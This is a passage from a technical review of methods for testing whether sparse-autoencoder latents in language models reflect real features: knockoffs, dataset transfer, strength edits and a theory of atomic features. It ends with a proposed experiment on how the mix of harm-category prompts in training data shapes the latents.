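Even with perfect copies, the method would only show that a latent is associated with a label, because the calculation doesn't use the language model's answers. It compares each latent with its copy on the same texts and labels, so it can rule out luck but not accidental patterns in the dataset. If positive reviews in the dataset ended in exclamation marks more often than negative ones, a latent for exclamation marks could pass, whether or not the model uses it to judge sentiment. Enkhbayar acknowledges that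 his method does not establish that a latent plays a causal role.

### Transfer to new datasets

Accidental patterns should become less useful when the dataset changes. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested latents for answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used published SAEs with 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2. They chose latents on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, and then tested them on four other kinds of question:

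- short passages with questions in the style of SQuAD;
- yes-or-no questions about a passage;
- equations in which a variable might have no value;
- questions about the age of a named person, who might not be a celebrity.

On new SQuAD questions, the best single latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and linear probes about 0.9. Results varied widely on the other datasets. Several latents and the probe did well on equations, while a few latents did well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents and the probe all did badly on the yes-or-no questions. The abstract of a later version of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* describes the latents' transfer as ranging from almost random to better than that of linear probes.

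When a latent fails to transfer, the SAE may still contain another that would work. Heindrich and colleagues searched the other datasets directly and found good latents for the yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but these were not the latents they had found using SQuAD. Combining more latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. However, searching 131,000 latents on one small dataset may also find some that respond to accidental patterns in it, so the new latents would need their own transfer test.

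The results depended heavily on the examples used to search for latents. When the team chose latents on the yes-or-no questions instead, results could get much worse on all datasets. The unanswerable questions in that collection were made by pairing a question with the wrong passage, which is only one way for a question to be unanswerable.

A transfer test checks the same latent against the same concept on a new dataset. Passing shows that the latent doesn't rely on a pattern found only in the first dataset, but it may still rely on one that all the datasets share. If every harmful prompt in three collections is an instruction and every harmless one is a question, a latent for instructions will pass a test for harmfulness. The result also depends on the new text chosen. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for living rooms worked in English but not in French.

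### Edits to a latent's strength

To learn whether a latent affects the model's answers, researchers can change its strength and let the model continue. The simplest version replaces the activation with an edited reconstruction, which also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe an edit that avoids this by adding only the change to the original activation:

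$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the latent strengths before and after the edit. In the earlier toy example, the activation for "tellurium" was (2, 0.5) and its reconstruction was (1.8, 0). If a researcher switches off the chemical-element latent and uses the new reconstruction, the activation becomes (0, 0). With the formula above it becomes (0.2, 0.5), which keeps the 0.5 along the cooking direction. In the first case, a change in the model's answer could come from losing that 0.5.

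Other controls are to edit a different latent by the same amount, to use only strengths that occur naturally, and to check for effects on unrelated answers. Another reason for caution is that the frozen baselines, which are SAEs with partly random directions, can also produce successful edits.

Even a well-controlled edit can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changes the answer through a route that the model does not normally use. Suppose one number in an activation is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but no later layer uses it. A second number is always 0 in normal use, but a nonzero value would change the model's answer. The direction (1, 1), midway between the two, separates positive from negative reviews perfectly. If a researcher moves the activation of a negative review, (−1, 0), along this direction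 until its value there matches that of a positive review, (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). The answer changes because the second number is now 1, although the model never used that number to judge reviews.

Switching off a latent can also wrongly suggest that the model doesn't normally use it. If the model has another route to the same answer, the output may not change.

This test changes only the latent's strength and keeps the text and the SAE fixed. If the answer stays the same, that is only weak evidence that the latent doesn't matter, because the model may reach the same answer by another route. A changed answer shows that the edit affects the model, but the latent's label could still be wrong. Stronger evidence would also include changing the concept in the text to check that the latent and the answer change together, and testing other possible routes through the model.

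### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) derive what SAEs should find from a general assumption, instead of testing latents one by one. They assume that a model builds each representation from at most $K$ of $M$ features, and that the features' directions are distinct enough for the representation to determine which features are present. They call such features atomic. If the features appear in enough combinations, any set of fewer than $M$ directions that describes every representation exactly must use at least $2K$ directions for some representations.

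Their main result, the recovery principle, is that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features, trained with suitable sparsity, recovers the features that are most common in its training text, and that a wider SAE recovers those plus less common ones. On this theory, changing the training text changes which real features an SAE finds but does not create a different set of equally valid features.

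The proof guarantees the recovery of far fewer features than the frequency rule suggests. It covers a feature only if that feature's frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all the features too rare for the SAE to represent. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows as $m^{1 - 1/\alpha}$ for an SAE with $m$ latents. With $\alpha = 1.5$, an SAE a thousand times as wide is guaranteed to recover only ten times as many features. With $\alpha = 1$, which is Zipf's law, the guaranteed number does not grow as a power of the width. In the team's simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the proof guarantees.

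The team tested three predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. The first is that many latents in a small SAE should have counterparts in every larger one. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each of five SAEs with up to 131,072 latents.

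The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different text will share the features common in both. The team trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections, including one pair that separated Wikipedia from other data and another pair split at random. Any two SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, gave an overlap of at most 15% and usually near zero, so similar data alone does not explain the agreement between the SAEs.

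The third prediction is that wide enough SAEs should have latents for both general and specific concepts, even if the general ones disappear at medium widths. The best latent for texts beginning with "a" detected 96% of those beginning with "ab" in an SAE with 512 latents, 24% in one with 2,048 and 95% in one with 131,072. This suggests that absorption can reverse as SAEs grow, but the team also let more latents fire in the wider SAEs, from 32 up to 128. The dip disappeared when they let as many fire in the narrow ones, so too few active latents may have caused most of the loss.

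The theory's assumption excludes some difficult cases, including the earlier instability example, where Peng, Kleinberg and Garg would need to recover twenty features in one plane. Any three directions in a plane can be combined to cancel out, which violates the assumption. The team tested only embedding models and suggests testing activations inside language models next.

These comparisons keep the model fixed and vary the SAE's width or training text. They can rule out latents that depend on one SAE, but recurring latents could still reflect words and phrases common to all the texts. Repeating the comparisons on a model with random weights would show how much of the recurrence comes from the text.

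### What each test can exclude

| Test | Held fixed | Varied | Can exclude | Cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | True features | SAE type | Explained variance as proof of correct latents | Different behaviour on real activations |
| Partly random SAEs | Model and text | How much the SAE can learn | Scores due only to having many latents | Latents for word patterns the model never learned |
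| Inserted words, paraphrases | Model and latent | Text | A name that is too broad | A latent the model does not use |
| Knockoffs | Texts and labels | Latent or its copy | Associations due to luck | Accidental patterns in the dataset |
| Transfer | Latent and concept | Dataset | Patterns peculiar to one dataset | Patterns common to all the datasets |
| Edits | Text and SAE | Latent's strength | Correlation with no effect on the model | Routes the model does not normally use |
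| Matches between SAEs | Model | Width or training text | Latents peculiar to one SAE | Word patterns common to all the texts |

### A proposed design for measuring data effects

None of the tests in the table measures how a larger or more varied harm category changes an SAE's latents. The design proposed below aims to measure this by separating the number of prompts in a category from the number of sub-topics they cover, which the crime category in *LLMSymGuard* combined.

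Researchers would train every SAE on the same model and layer, with the same width, sparsity and number of steps. They would change only one category, such as fraud, and fill the rest of the training mix with general text and a constant set of other prompts. Suppose each SAE has 73,728 latents and trains on 500 million tokens. By the one-over-width rule, a sub-topic then needs about 6,800 mentions for an even chance of getting its own latent. If each prompt mentions its sub-topic five times, four mixes would give these predictions:

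| Mix | Fraud prompts | Sub-topics | Mentions per sub-topic | Sub-topics likely to have a latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 5 | 10,000 | Most of the 5 |
| B | 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 | Few |
| C | 100,000 | 5 | 100,000 | Nearly all 5, perhaps split further |
| D | 100,000 | 50 | 10,000 | Most of the 50 |

Adding sub-topics without adding prompts makes each sub-topic rarer, so B should have fewer such latents than A even though it covers more sub-topics. Sub-topics are equally frequent in A and D, so comparing those two shows the effect of covering more sub-topics. If the number of latents depended only on the number of prompts, A and B would have the same number, as would C and D.

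All the SAEs should be tested on the same set of prompts, with equal numbers from every category and sub-topic, including some sub-topics that appear in none of the mixes. The set should also include harmless prompts with similar wording. Researchers would choose the best latent for each sub-topic on one half of the set and score it on the other. They would also train a linear probe to test whether the model's activations distinguish the sub-topic. The model is the same for all four mixes, so the probe's result applies to each of them. If the probe detects a sub-topic but no latent does, that sub-topic is missing from the SAE.

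Researchers can measure how many matches arise by chance by shuffling the category labels among the prompts and repeating the whole scoring procedure, perhaps a thousand times. Shuffling keeps the size of each category but breaks its link to the content. The same test could be applied to the counts in *LLMSymGuard* without retraining anything. If shuffled labels linked about 130 of the 134 latents to crime, as the earlier chance calculation suggests they might, the actual count of 131 would be weak evidence that those latents represent crime. Prompts made from one template should share a label during shuffling, because otherwise the test would count near-copies as independent evidence.

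Each mix also needs several seeds, and every SAE should start from different weights. With five SAEs per mix, there are 252 ways to divide the ten SAEs into two groups of five, so if the mix made no difference, all five SAEs from D would have more fraud latents than all five from A only once in 252 times. With two seeds per mix, the same separation would happen by chance once in six times. To compare the latents themselves, researchers would match latents between SAEs from different mixes and between SAEs from the same mix, and attribute to the data only the extra disagreement between mixes.

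Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor to train an SAE of this size on 500 million tokens, so training the twenty SAEs would take about 240 hours, a moderate amount of computing. Repeating the experiment with self-harm as the changing category would show whether the result is specific to fraud.

Several studies have run parts of this design. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, the Qwen experiment on harmful requests, changed the training text but used only one seed. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* included the comparison with seeds, and Smith and colleagues varied the number of repeated prompts. None of the three controlled the number of sub-topics. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg split their data both by source and at random, and so came closest to separating the effect of content from the effect of drawing a different sample.
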